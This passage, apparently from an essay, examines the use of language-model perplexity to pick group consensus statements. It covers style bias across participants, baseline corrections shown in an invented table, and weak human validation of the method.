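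Perplexity may also reward platitudes, because a statement that stays close to what everyone already shares tends to be generic. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which AI agents write and rank statements for their users, and the Schulze method picks the winner. The paper compares ten ways of producing a statement. Its two model judges rated the platform's own method the most representative, but gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how directly a policymaker could act on them.

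Perplexities may also not be comparable between participants. If someone writes in dialect, in fragments or with unusual spelling, a model prompted with their opinion may predict more text in the same style and give a low probability to any statement in standard prose. That person would then have the highest perplexity for every candidate and determine the choice, even if they agreed with most of the candidates. The reported figures are maxima, so they don't show whether one participant determined the result throughout. The Habermas Machine has a related weakness, because language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, as Tessler and colleagues warned in 2026. There, the error distorts a person's ranking but doesn't give them extra influence.

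### A neutral statement as the zero point

One remedy is to subtract each participant's perplexity for a neutral statement, such as a plain description of the issue. In this invented example, participant 3 has an unusual style. Bold marks the worst-off participant for each statement.

| Participant | Neutral | Statement A | Statement B | A minus neutral | B minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
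| 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 | −2 | **+2** |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | **11** | **10** | **−1** | −2 |

On raw perplexity, B wins because its worst score is 10 and A's is 11, and participant 3 alone determines this result. After the subtraction, A wins because its worst score is −1 and B's is +2. A improves on the neutral statement for everyone, while B is worse than the neutral statement for participant 1.

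Subtracting average losses instead of perplexities would give excess loss, the general form of this correction. This amounts to dividing each perplexity by the neutral one, and A wins again, by 0.92 to 1.40. Subtracting perplexities and dividing them can give different rankings, since a fall from 12 to 11 is larger in points than a fall from 4 to 3.2 but smaller as a percentage. Division is probably better if an unusual style adds about the same loss to every token.

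The neutral statement is a disagreement point, so it has to be fair. If it leans towards one side, participants on the other side have a high baseline, and almost any statement seems to serve them well. Averaging over several statements written from different sides would reduce this risk.

Correcting for fluency requires subtracting a different baseline, the log-probability that the same model gives the statement with no opinion in the prompt. This baseline is the same for every participant, so subtracting it doesn't change who is worst off under a given statement, but it removes the advantage of statements that are easy to predict. Blair and Larson don't use this difference in the search, but they compute it in a separate test, where telling the model that it was morning mainly changed the relative probabilities of "spaghetti" and "pancakes".

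They also propose choosing a statement at random, with selection probabilities that maximize the product of the participants' expected utilities (the Nash product). A participant's utility for a statement is the probability that their model assigns to the whole statement. Multiplying all of one participant's utilities by a constant doesn't change the selection probabilities, so the rule needs no correction for a participant's style if that style lowers the probability of every statement by the same factor. However, the method has to list every possible statement, and the published test used an artificial example with only 81.

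### Checks with people

Blair and Larson's only human ratings come from 42 people who had written opinions on abortion and who each rated five statements on a scale from 1 to 5. A statement's average log-probability under a model prompted with a person's opinion correlated with that person's ratings. The correlation rose as the prompt included more of the opinion, though Blair and Larson call it "still somewhat low" with the full text. Because they calculated it separately for each person, it supports using likelihood to rank statements for one participant, but not to make the comparisons between participants that the max-min rule requires.

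No participants rated the statements that the search produced. The HABERMOLT experiments show that model judges are an uncertain substitute. Low and colleagues had a model write statements with and without an instruction to be specific. One judge preferred the version written with the instruction in 26% of decisive comparisons, and the other preferred it in 87%. Bakker and colleagues did have people rate statements chosen by the max-min rule, and the rule did not help the least satisfied participant.

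Blair and Larson advise using the statements as material for further discussion rather than as binding decisions. Participants could then rate each statement alongside a neutral one, which would test the search and provide a baseline from their own judgments.
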